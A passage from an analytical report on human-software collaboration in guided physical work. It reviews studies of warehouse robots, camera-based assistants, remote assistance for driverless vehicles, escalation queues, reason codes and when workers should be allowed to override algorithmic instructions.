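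Because output stayed stable, the time pickers spent choosing probably did not reduce it much. But a trial with 18 volunteers could have missed a small gain or loss, and the volunteers may have liked the idea more than their colleagues would. Workers' own estimates of the effect may also be too optimistic. *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle* (Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a similar system in which 11 of 17 interviewees strongly believed that it would improve their performance.

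Letting pickers choose from a list of orders could make some workarounds unnecessary. The Amazon picker who logged out to avoid a slow route might have chosen another order instead. But if everyone chose the easy orders, the heavy ones would wait until they were urgent or go to whoever came back last. A company could prevent this by including at least one older order in every list and giving more credit for difficult ones. The system also doesn't help a picker who chooses an order and then finds an empty shelf.

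### Leading or following a robot

In a 2021 experiment by Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster, pickers were 8.3% more productive when they led a robot than when they followed it. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the pickers made 0.66 fewer errors per 20 minutes when they followed.

Correcting the extra errors may therefore cancel out the productivity gain. In an hour, leading would produce about five minutes' worth of extra picking but also two extra errors, so it would save time only if each error took less than about two and a half minutes to correct.

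In a 2023 paper, Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster reported that job satisfaction rose whether people led or followed a robot, but rose more when they followed. Following also improved pickers' self-esteem. This seems to conflict with the productivity result, especially since *MH&L News* linked the 8.3% gain to the theory that people are more motivated when they have more autonomy. If autonomy explained both results, pickers should have been faster and more satisfied when they led.

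The results are compatible because output and satisfaction measure different things. Leading may make a picker faster, but it takes more effort because she has to find each location and set the pace. Following may be more pleasant, even if she sometimes waits for the robot, because she can leave the navigation to it. Leading could also save time without affecting motivation. If a pick takes 30 seconds, an 8.3% gain in output shortens it to 27.7 seconds, and a picker might save those 2.3 seconds by reading the next location as she walks.

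Hosseini and colleagues ran a larger experiment from September to December 2022. They recruited 352 vocational students in the Netherlands who were training for logistics jobs and put them in a test warehouse with 162 storage locations and a real vehicle. Participants had to pick either 77 or 231 products.

| | Led the vehicle | Followed the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, 77 products | 93.1% | 91.5% |
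| Correct picks, 231 products | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 77 products | 1.88 | 2.55 |
| Boredom (1 to 5), 231 products | 1.89 | 2.17 |

In the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, people who led were more accurate, which is the opposite of the 2021 result. Nearly all of the difference came from the heavier workload. The experiment had far more participants than earlier ones of this kind, including those by Pasparakis and colleagues, which Hosseini and colleagues say typically had 27 to 60 students.

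Autonomy may not explain the difference, because the people who led had very little of it. The researchers told them that the vehicle was following their movements, but in both groups it drove a fixed route with the same stops in the same order. The vehicle also moved on only after the participant confirmed a pick, so it did not rush those who followed.

The groups used different screens. People who led wore a phone on one arm that showed the current and next orders, while people who followed read a tablet on the back of the vehicle. At the shelf, a picker who led could glance at her arm to confirm the item and quantity, but one who followed might have had to remember what the tablet said. Relying on memory for 231 products could cause many mistakes. A company should therefore try moving the screen before it concludes that pickers need to lead.

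These experiments show that the division of work between picker and robot can affect speed, accuracy and boredom. They don't show whether a picker who leads the robot is more likely to notice that the software has sent her to the wrong shelf, because none of them gave pickers a wrong instruction or a way to override one.

### Assistants that watch the task

An assistant with a camera can adapt its guidance to what the worker has done. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for an augmented reality headset. It gives instructions by voice and on the display, and compares the camera's view with a list of steps. If the user seems to do a step out of order or takes too long, the assistant asks whether there is a problem. Asking is a sensible response to a possible override, because a technician may have a good reason to change the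 order.

Twelve people at an American university used the assistant to make tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and to apply a tourniquet. On first attempts, they succeeded at 70% of tasks with the assistant, 29% with paper instructions and 20% with only a description of the goal. The assistant was slower, averaging 187 seconds compared with 144 for paper.

The difference in success is large, but it rests on few attempts. The 28.57% success rate with paper could mean as few as two successes in seven attempts. People also made mistakes on similar shares of the steps with the assistant (16%) and with paper (18%), so the evidence that the assistant prevents errors is weaker than the success rates suggest.

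*Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a headset camera to generate pictures and short videos of the next step, showing the user's own tools and materials. It is meant to save people from having to adapt a standard demonstration to their own setup. In a laboratory study, 24 people aged 20 to 32 made a matcha latte and red-bean mochi, set a table and arranged flowers. They used generated guidance for two tasks and ready-made guidance for the other two.

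Participants met 93% of the quality criteria with the generated guidance and 87% with the ready-made version. They took about the same time overall with both, but confirmed that a step was finished about a second sooner with the generated guidance. Quality was lower with the generated pictures only for table setting, where half of the participants placed the dessert spoon and fork correctly, compared with 10 of 12 with the ready-made guidance. This could be chance, but personalized pictures also add little when the arrangement is standard, and they create more opportunities for error.

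The generated guidance often contained faults. In an earlier test of image and video models on 15 kinds of physical task, Wu and colleagues found at least one problem in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. In the laboratory study, participants reported incorrect or mismatched guidance in 26 of 48 trials with the generated version and in 21 of 48 with the ready-made one.

A familiar setting can make a wrong picture more convincing. One participant said of seeing their own materials, "That makes me think this must be how it should be done." Another repeated steps until the result matched the generated picture exactly. Others noticed obvious faults, such as a cup with two handles, and ignored them. Errors that look plausible are probably harder to dismiss, because the user can't tell whether the picture or their own work is wrong.

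Neither study deliberately included wrong instructions, so neither measured how often people followed them. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of different errors on people's actions to future research. A useful next step would be to put deliberate errors in a camera-based assistant's guidance, as Rejc did in her juice-mixing experiment, and compare designs, such as those with and without a standard photograph beside the generated one.

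### The designs compared

The ratings below show how well the evidence supports using each design for automated guidance in physical work, so a design with a low rating may still work.

| Design | Error it is meant to reduce | Where researchers tested it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | Overreliance and underreliance | Online meal choices | Weak; no clear benefit |
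| Explanation | Overreliance and underreliance | Several decision tasks | Moderate; helps if the advice is easy to check |
| Cognitive forcing | Overreliance | Online meal choices, psychiatric risk decisions | Mixed; little or no effect on some people |
| Adjustable output | Underreliance | Forecasting and prediction tasks | Moderate for use of the software, weak for catching its errors |
| Worker's forecast in the advice | Underreliance | Vending machine company | Promising; one field experiment with real workers |
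| Help that adapts to trust | Overreliance and underreliance | Online science questions and diagnoses | Weak; small groups, and trust is hard to detect |
| Choice of next order | Orders that do not suit the picker | Working warehouse and laboratory | Moderate for well-being, weak for output |
| Leading a robot | Slow or inaccurate picking | Test warehouses | Mixed; experiments disagree about accuracy |
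| Camera-based assistant | Missed or badly done steps | Laboratory, with 12 and 24 people | Weak; no test with planted errors |

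## Escalation when the worker and the software disagree

Some disagreements will remain even with a better screen. A packer may find that none of the boxes on her menu will hold a lamp, or a technician may doubt a step that could ruin a pump. Someone else then has to decide, and the company needs a way to get the case to that person.

Escalation designs differ in who starts the escalation, whether work stops in the meantime, and who makes the decision. The worker or the software can start it, or a monitor can, such as a dispatcher who notices that a van has not moved for half an hour.

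| Design | Who starts it | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception code | Worker | Usually one task | A preset rule, or a person if the rule puts the task on hold |
| Supervisor approval | Worker | One task | Supervisor |
| Stop cord | Worker | The whole line, if nobody fixes the problem in time | Worker and team leader |
| Remote expert | Technician | One job | Technician or expert, as the company chooses |
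| Remote desk | Software | Sometimes the vehicle | Often the software, after a person advises it |

### Exception codes and supervisor approval

An exception code records why a worker could not or did not follow an instruction. The picker at the empty shelf opens a menu, chooses a reason and enters the number of units she found. The software then applies a preset rule. The code can lead to an escalation only if that rule puts the task on hold, as IBM's does for missing inventory. If the software offers another location instead, no one has to make a decision about the exception.

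A preset rule gets the picker back to work in seconds, but it covers only the cases its designers foresaw. A menu that offers only "short", "damaged" and "missing", for example, has no entry for a shelf blocked by a colleague's trolley, so the picker will probably choose whichever code lets her move on.

When an override requires supervisor approval, a packer who wants a larger box for a lamp requests one, the software holds the order, and a supervisor accepts or rejects the request. Microsoft's restriction on who can cancel stuck work has a similar effect. Approval can prevent expensive mistakes, but it moves the decision from the packer, who is holding the lamp, to someone who may see only a line of text on a screen.

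Requiring a supervisor's approval takes time. If a supervisor spends two minutes on each request and rejects one in 100, he spends more than three hours reviewing requests for each one he rejects. A company can use its approval records to find the types of request that supervisors almost never reject, and stop requiring approval for them.

The IBM and Microsoft manuals only describe these functions, so they are not evidence that codes or approvals lead to better decisions.

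### Stop cords

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord without asking permission. A signal shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if the car reaches the end of that work area before they fix the problem, and it stays stopped until they do. This delay keeps small problems from stopping everyone.

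A similar button in a warehouse would be most useful for errors that repeat. Suppose a wrong measurement makes the software choose too small a box for 40 lamps a day, and a packer spends 30 seconds replacing each box. The overrides take 20 minutes a day until someone corrects the record. If one packer could suspend that instruction at every bench, and a supervisor then spent five minutes measuring the lamp, the company would recover those five minutes on the first day. A mistaken report would also affect every bench, so someone would have to check it quickly.

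Toyota's long use of the cord shows that a factory can operate while letting workers stop the line. Toyota also trains its workers and keeps team leaders nearby to respond, so its experience doesn't isolate the effect of the cord itself. A warehouse that added a stop button but kept strict quotas and had nobody free to respond would be copying Toyota's equipment without the practices that support it.

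### Remote experts and remote desks

A field technician who doubts a repair instruction often has no colleague nearby. A remote expert service lets him call a specialist who sees the machine through his phone or headset camera. The specialist may ask him to test a part or mark a spot on the picture, and they then agree on the next step.

The specialist may know hundreds of similar machines, but the technician can feel a loose bolt or smell burning that the camera does not pick up. The company should therefore decide in advance whose decision is final. For example, it could let either of them stop a dangerous step and let the specialist choose which part to fit.

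This describes the design but does not show that it works. A company could test it by planting wrong instructions, as Rejc did with her juice-mixing rig, and comparing technicians who can call an expert with those who cannot.

Remote desks let a group of people help many machines. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless freight trucks, described its remote help system in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. A truck that meets an unusual road closure can request help from a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania. The specialist can offer information or advice but cannot steer. The truck follows a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

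Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles, according to its letter to the senator in February 2026. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to the pool. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Agents therefore have a reason to answer quickly, as pickers with a quota do, but also to be careful.

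Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Tesla's letter.

At Aurora and Waymo, the software can reject a remote assistant's advice, so it keeps the final decision even when it requests help. This is only a partial safeguard. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Software can reject bad advice only if it has other evidence that the advice is bad, and a vehicle that requests help may lack that evidence.

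All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff intervene. Their letters show how those staff are organised, but not how much the vehicles depend on them or how often their advice is right.

### When the software asks a person to take over

A takeover request signals that the person must do something the software had been doing. The person has to notice the request, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out.

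Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, tested such requests on 122 undergraduates in a driving simulator. Each student made seven drives in a car that mostly drove itself. On the fourth drive, the car approached roadworks in its lane. For some students, the car avoided the roadworks. For others, it sounded a tone about six seconds before a collision as a signal to take over. For the rest, it neither reacted nor gave a warning.

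Of the students who heard the tone, 98% avoided a crash, compared with 38% of those who got no warning. Those who avoided a crash first reacted after an average of 3.20 seconds with the tone and 4.05 seconds without it. A driver who heard the tone therefore had less than three seconds left after starting to react.

Even 3.2 seconds may be less time than a person needs to grasp a situation. Mishler timed the first slight turn of the wheel or press of the brake, which a student could make before understanding the problem. The students also had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and knew that a request might come. A supervisor who has to leave another job and find out what a picker has already tried will need much longer.

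The request also lowered trust in the car. After the fourth drive, students who had heard the tone trusted the car less than those whose car had avoided the roadworks. They did not trust it significantly more than students whose car had missed the hazard, although Mishler could not show that these two groups trusted it equally. Trust in both groups recovered only partly over the next three drives, which went smoothly.

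The car that asked for help prevented nearly all the crashes, but students did not rate it as significantly more useful than the one that missed the roadworks. A company that relied on these ratings might see no reason to prefer the safer design.

Two earlier studies that Mishler discusses, by Gold and colleagues and by Körber and colleagues, found no fall in trust. Their participants had received three requests before the final rating, so trust may have fallen and recovered by then. In *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, Mishler and Chen (2020) point out that the usual comparison of trust before and after an experiment cannot show such changes.

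In two simulator experiments with takeover scenarios, Qu, Zhou and colleagues found that trust rose in the short term but had dropped after four months (*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*).

Some loss of trust is reasonable, as it is after a failure. The tone in Mishler's experiment came without a reason, and he suggests that an explanation could help. But explanations made no difference to trust in Körber and colleagues' experiment. In packing, a worker who saw a message such as "Height not recorded: choose a box" would at least know what to check.

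People may also become less willing to help software that has failed. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) describes a computer game in which 54 people moved boxes with a virtual robot, and either partner could call for help with a heavy box. When the robot failed, people trusted it less and became less trustworthy themselves, under a definition of trustworthiness that includes wanting to help. The game had a time limit, so avoiding an unreliable partner could also have been a sensible way to score more points. A packer who ignores prompts from unreliable software may likewise be trying to get more done in the time available.

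### Asking for confirmation after repeated errors

Software could also require a person's confirmation after it has made several errors. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for construction robots. In the laboratory study, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that first delivered bricks and then counted them. It failed once in each task and apologised. After the first failure, 90% of participants would have given it another chance, but only 63% would have after the second.

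Naderi and colleagues propose that after two errors a robot should show evidence for its results, ask a person to confirm its next action, or switch to a safer procedure. They did not test this, and they list automatic escalation after two consecutive errors as a subject for future trials on building sites. Their figures only weakly support a limit of two errors, because the second failure came in a different task from the first, and some participants may have objected more to a wrong count than to a wrong delivery.

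If errors are independent and a share *p* of instructions is wrong, the two wrong instructions in a row that trigger the rule occur after an average of (1 + *p*) ÷ *p*² instructions. With 1 instruction in 50 wrong, that takes about 2,550 instructions, or six hours for a picker who makes 420 picks an hour. With 1 in 5 wrong, it takes 30 instructions, or about four minutes. The rule would therefore take effect quickly after a serious fault and rarely interrupt a picker whose software is working normally.

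The software could register an error only if someone reported it. It would also need a rule for when to return to normal, such as after 20 correct instructions in a row. Having the picker confirm each instruction would add a few seconds per pick, but if a supervisor had to confirm them, one faulty update could send him hundreds of requests.

### The queue for a supervisor

Suppose a supervisor can resolve an average of 30 cases an hour and handles them in the order they arrive. In the standard model of such a queue, cases arrive at random and the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution. The average time from report to resolution is then 1 ÷ (30 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of cases arriving per hour.

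| Cases per hour | Share of the time he is busy | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

A 35% increase in cases, from 20 to 27 an hour, more than triples the average time because it leaves the supervisor little spare time to catch up when several cases arrive together.

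A picker with a target of 420 picks an hour loses 42 picks if she escalates and waits six minutes for an answer, and 140 if she waits 20. Picking the wrong item as instructed takes her less than nine seconds. Falsely reporting the right item as missing is nearly as quick, and may bring up another task. Unless her manager excuses the wait, escalating honestly hurts her record more than either alternative.

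Waiting can also waste the company's labour. If a wrong pick takes 15 minutes to fix, a six-minute escalation is worthwhile, because it uses eight minutes of labour including the supervisor's two. A 20-minute escalation uses 22 minutes, which is longer than fixing the mistake would take. The company can avoid most of this loss by letting the picker set the disputed task aside and continue with others, and by requiring a full stop only when continuing would be dangerous or cause expensive damage.

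If pickers give up on escalating, the queue gets shorter. A manager who looks only at waiting times could conclude that the software had improved, when workers had just stopped reporting its errors.

At 27 cases an hour, adding a second supervisor to the same queue would cut the average time to resolve an escalated case from 20 minutes to about two and a half. A cheaper remedy is to send each case with a photograph, the original instruction and a note of what the worker has tried. If this saved 30 seconds per case, one supervisor could resolve 40 cases an hour, and the average would fall to under five minutes.

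### An overloaded desk in San Francisco

The formula assumes that cases arise independently, but a power cut or faulty update can cause many at once. This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their many requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited long enough to add to the congestion.

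The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

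The staffing figures in Waymo's later letter illustrate the problem. If 1,500 vehicles asked for help at once and 70 agents spent 30 seconds on each request, the agents would need nearly 11 minutes to clear them all. They would also have to serve other cities, and vehicles might ask again at the next dark signal.

The order in which agents handle requests also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stalled vehicles were blocking others. Agents who answered requests in the order they arrived might free a car that still had nowhere to go. The same could happen in a warehouse if a supervisor dealt with ten missing shirts before a pallet that was blocking the aisle. Waymo told city officials that it had since created a triage system.

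Waymo also said it would give vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic signals more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests to human agents, but it also removes a human check. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often agents had stopped a vehicle from making a mistake. Waymo says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, which suggests that many checks add little. It does not say how often the remaining answers prevent an error.

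Another remedy is to reduce the work before the desk falls behind. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. When necessary, it brings in more of them, transfers cases to another centre or makes fewer vehicles available, according to its letter. A warehouse could similarly stop releasing orders from an aisle with bad stock records until someone recounts the stock.

### How reason codes can correct the software

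An override fixes one parcel, but recording the reason for it can improve later instructions. For example, a packer who changes a box could enter "item larger than recorded". The software would count these entries for each product, and someone would measure the products that appeared repeatedly and correct their records. Every packer would then get a better box size for those products.

Aurora similarly records each remote assistance session for its trucks and reviews the recordings to improve its software and policies. A reason code can show whether a packer was protecting a fragile lamp or saving effort, if she fills it in truthfully, which a record of box sizes alone can't show.

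Careless entries make the record less useful. Suppose workers override 1,000 instructions in a month, 200 of them because of wrong measurements. "Wrong measurements" is at the top of the menu, and for 30% of overrides, whatever the real reason, the worker taps the top entry without reading it. The company receives 440 reports of wrong measurements, 240 of them false.

The company can probably still find the bad records. If the 200 true reports concern 20 products, each of those products appears about ten times, while the careless reports are scattered across thousands of products. The company would waste little time if it measured only the products with several reports.

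Deliberately false codes are more harmful because they can form a pattern. If pickers report an item on a high shelf as missing to avoid fetching a ladder, their reports will look the same as if the item had run out. If the reports also reset the recorded stock to zero, the company might reorder goods it already has. Software trained on these reports would also wrongly learn to associate that shelf with missing stock.

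The company can count the stock after a random sample of reports to estimate how many are false. It can also add a code for "hard to reach" and not penalise workers for using it. Workers then have less reason to lie, and the company learns which items are poorly placed.

Software could also flag a doubtful code immediately. If a picker reports an item as missing two minutes after a colleague took one from a full shelf, her screen could prompt her to look again. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for robots, which would compare the assumptions behind a person's instruction with sensor data and other records before acting. They evaluated this early proposal on ten everyday cases. The picker would still have to be able to confirm her report, since the record may be wrong.

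Workers also need to see that their reports have an effect. A packer who has reported the same lamp five times and still gets the small box has little reason to choose the code carefully on the sixth report.

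## When a worker should be able to override

A packer whose reports change nothing may wonder why she can't choose the box herself. Permission to override can include three different powers, and a worker may have a good claim to one and none to the others, so a single yes-or-no setting is too crude.

### Three powers

The **power to stop** lets a worker refuse or pause an action until someone else decides. To use it well, she only has to recognise that something may be wrong. The **power to do something else** lets her replace the action with one of her own, so she also has to know of a better one. The **power to change the plan for others** lets her change her colleagues' instructions, for example by suspending a box size at every bench, so she needs to know how the change will affect people she can't see.

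Mistakes with these powers also differ in how far they spread. If the packer stops for no good reason, one order waits, and if she chooses a worse box, one parcel costs more to send. If she wrongly suspends a box size, every packer loses time. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a driver can't safely halt in a motorway lane and a technician can't safely walk away from a part that is about to fall. The power to stop therefore has to include making things safe first.

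Software can combine these powers in a single button. One Microsoft setting resets the recorded stock to zero when a picker reports a short pick. She may think she is only skipping one shelf, but she has also changed the plan for everyone who needs that item. A company could separate the two actions by sending her to another shelf immediately and leaving the stock record unchanged until someone has counted the items.

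### The case for discretion

The argument for letting a worker decide has four premises:

1. She has information the software lacks.
2. She can tell when that information matters.
3. She will use the power for that purpose.
4. She bears the harm or the blame if the instruction is wrong.

A worker's information, judgment and purpose determine whether her decisions will be better than the software's. If she bears the harm from mistakes, she may also have a fair claim to override the software, even when it is usually right.

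Knowledge of the particular case can help more than a good prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists performed better when they received contextual information that the AI did not have, while receiving the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

The strongest objection to letting workers override the software is that a company can instead collect the missing information and improve the software. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, modelled an analyst who sets limits on an algorithm's output. If the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data, these limits usually add nothing. But they also identify three cases in which human knowledge can help however much data there is: the algorithm lacks domain knowledge,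 its model of the problem is wrong, or its data are contaminated. Guided physical work has examples of all three. Route-planning software may have no record of a closed street, Picnic's software accounted only for the volume of groceries, and a seller can mistype the height of a lamp.

The worker's information must also differ from the software's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent. A driver who expects a traffic jam because he saw it on the same feed the app uses has no independent evidence of the jam.

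**Judgment.** People often fail to distinguish the cases where they know better. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people gave an algorithm's forecast the same weight in every case, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk on a field experiment with store managers, describes a worse pattern, called a "compliance trap". Managers departed most from the software's orders when it was most precise and were more inclined to comply when it was least precise, probably because they deferred to the software when demand was hard to predict and trusted themselves when it was easy.

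Some people recognise bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it estimated the risk incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Software design can also improve workers' judgment about when to override. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced prediction error by 25% by showing people which information the algorithm used. In another experiment, they reduced it by 34% by steering people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of information it lacked. At a packing bench, the screen could show the lamp's recorded height. The packer would then have a reason to change the box if the height was wrong, and less reason to choose a larger box for every lamp. She can also see whether the lamp fits,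 which is easier than forecasting demand. A driver who thinks another order of stops will save time is making a forecast, so the case for trusting his judgment is weaker.

A worker with good information and judgment may still override the software for another purpose, such as getting an easier job, or in a biased way. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than for a white one. It also cites child welfare staff whose discretion helped narrow racial disparities. A depot dispatcher who can change routes might give his friends the short ones.

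Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, uses a mathematical model to derive a test for when an employer should delegate a decision to a worker. She should do so only if she would make the same choice as the worker after seeing what the worker sees. A worker can pass this test even with selfish motives. On some orders, Alibaba's packers could pass it even if they chose larger boxes only to save effort.

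An employer's incentives affect when a worker overrides the software. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who compares her confidence in her own choice with the software's accuracy. If the software is right 80% of the time, she makes the fewest mistakes by following it whenever she is less than 80% sure of her choice. If the company rewards her for following it, and she values the reward as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy, she will follow it until she is 90% sure, and so give up some overrides that would have been right. An adherence target like the one TDU reported at UPS could have this effect. A penalty for relying on the software would lead her to override it even in some cases where it is more likely to be right than she is.

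Some evidence also suggests that loosening control can help the employer. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment with 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority from monitors to the officers reduced the prices they paid by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals. The experiment involved human monitors rather than software, and purchasing rather than physical work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that approval steps protect the employer's money.

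Most wrong instructions hurt someone other than the worker. If software tells a packer to use the wrong size of box for a lamp and the lamp breaks, the customer receives a broken lamp and the company pays for it. If the packer objects only because her manager will blame her, the company can stop blaming her and keep control of the box size. Even workers who could be hurt themselves aren't always cautious. A picker who is behind on her quota may walk under a damaged rack that a manager would have closed off.

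These are good objections to giving the worker every power, but she should still be able to stop when she is in danger, because a manager can cancel a written warning but can't bear an injury for her. If the company wants to keep control and free her from blame instead, it needs a firm rule that she won't be blamed. Cheon and Erickson describe managers as the only source of unpredictability for the Amazon workers they studied.

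### A rule for efficiency

Whether overriding saves more than it costs depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the worker can tell. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It weighs the chances of misses and false alarms by their costs and by how common failures are. The same reasoning gives a rule for overrides. Letting a worker override pays when

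*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

*p* is the share of instructions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the worker catches, and *L* is the average loss she avoids by catching one. *f* is the share of right instructions that she wrongly overrides, and *M* is the average loss from doing so. Her overrides prevent as much loss as they cause when *p* = *fM* ÷ (*dL* + *fM*).

In an invented example, a worker catches 60% of wrong instructions and saves 10 minutes each time. She also overrides 4% of right instructions and loses 2 minutes each time. On average, she saves 6 minutes per wrong instruction and loses 0.08 minutes per right one, so her overrides save time overall only if more than about 1.3% of instructions are wrong (0.08 ÷ 6.08). If 5% are wrong, her overrides save 30 minutes per 100 instructions and waste 7.6, for a gain of 22.4 minutes. If only 0.5% are wrong, they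 save 3 minutes and waste about 8, for a loss of about 5 minutes.

The rule leaves out the time the worker spends checking. If she spends five seconds checking each instruction, that adds 8.3 minutes per 100 instructions and raises the break-even point to 2.7%. A packer who sees the problem as she picks up the item spends almost no extra time checking.

#### When the loss is a serious injury

The same formula shows why workers should keep the right to stop even when the software is very rarely wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a company values avoiding one serious injury at $200,000 and a minute of work at 50 cents, so one injury counts as 400,000 minutes. Suppose also that workers recognise 60% of the instructions that would injure them, and that they stop at one safe instruction in 1,000, losing 10 minutes each time.

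If one instruction in a million would cause an injury, the right to stop saves 240,000 minutes per million instructions and uses about 10,000. It still saves more time than it uses if workers recognise only one danger in 20. At the original recognition rate of 60%, the time saved equals the time used when about one instruction in 24 million is dangerous.

This calculation measures a worker's injury and a late order in the same units, which many people would reject. Anyone who gives the injury more weight because it falls on one person, or because it is irreversible, has an even stronger reason to protect the worker's right to stop.

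The result doesn't automatically extend to letting a worker do something other than stop. A false stop wastes time, but an improvised alternative can itself injure someone, so *M* could be as large as *L*.

#### Why the numbers change with trust

A company can't measure *d* and *f* once and then treat them as fixed. In research on automated advice, the hit rate is the share of right recommendations that people accept, which is 1 − *f* in the rule. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject, which is *d*. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses both measures.

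In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust depended on how reliable the system was. The hit rate was 93% with the more reliable automation and 88% with the less reliable, so *f* was 7% and 12%, respectively. Among people who received the most transparent advice, those with the more reliable automation also rejected fewer of its mistakes.

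The table applies the rule to invented workers with different levels of trust. As before, *L* is 10 minutes and *M* is 2.

| Worker's trust | *d* | *f* | Break-even *p* | Result per 100 instructions if 5% are wrong | Result if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, after a recent failure | 80% | 15% | 3.6% | +11.5 minutes | −25.9 minutes |
| Moderate | 60% | 4% | 1.3% | +22.4 minutes | −5.0 minutes |
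| High, after a long run of successes | 30% | 1% | 0.7% | +13.1 minutes | −0.5 minutes |

The distrustful worker catches the most errors, but she also rejects so many right instructions that her overrides save less time than those of the worker with moderate trust. If the company then fixes the software and her trust doesn't recover, she loses nearly 26 minutes per 100 instructions. Her trust could plausibly lag behind the fix. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted. The company could withdraw her override, but showing her that the errors have stopped might work as well and would leave her able to catch later errors.

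### Evidence on granting the power

The nearest randomized evidence on override power concerns what shops should stock, rather than picking, packing or driving. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of car replacement parts. A data-driven tool recommended removing products from particular shops, and merchants could overrule it. For each product, the retailer followed the tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen group of shops and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

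The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the result depended on the type of product:

| Stage of the product's life | Effect of merchants' overrides on profitability |
|---|---|
| Growth | Increased |
| Mature | Decreased |
| Declining | Decreased |

A product in its growth stage has little sales history, so a merchant is more likely to know something that isn't in the tool's data than they would be for an older part with years of sales.

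The merchants also overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Overriding that often makes it hard to be selective. If 20 of every 100 recommendations were wrong and the merchants caught them all, they would still have rejected 51 of the 80 right ones.

These results seem to conflict with Kesavan and colleagues' other experiment with car parts shops, in which human adjustments raised profits. In that experiment, people adjusted the forecasts that went into the algorithm, whereas the merchants reversed its decisions. Correcting an input may be the better use of a person's knowledge, because the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation. But the decisions differed in other ways, so comparing the two experiments can't establish this. In both, people helped most where the software had little historical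 data.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a 2010 study by van Donselaar and colleagues, analysed 19,417 combinations of item and store from five shops in a supermarket chain. It was not a randomized experiment. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The analysis suggests that they improved on the software by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, which the software did not account for.

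Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method based on the managers' changes. It outperformed the managers by spreading the handling work more evenly while keeping a similar average stock level. A good override may therefore be most valuable while the company is still learning from it. Once the software accounts for handling costs, a manager who keeps making the same correction could make the order worse.

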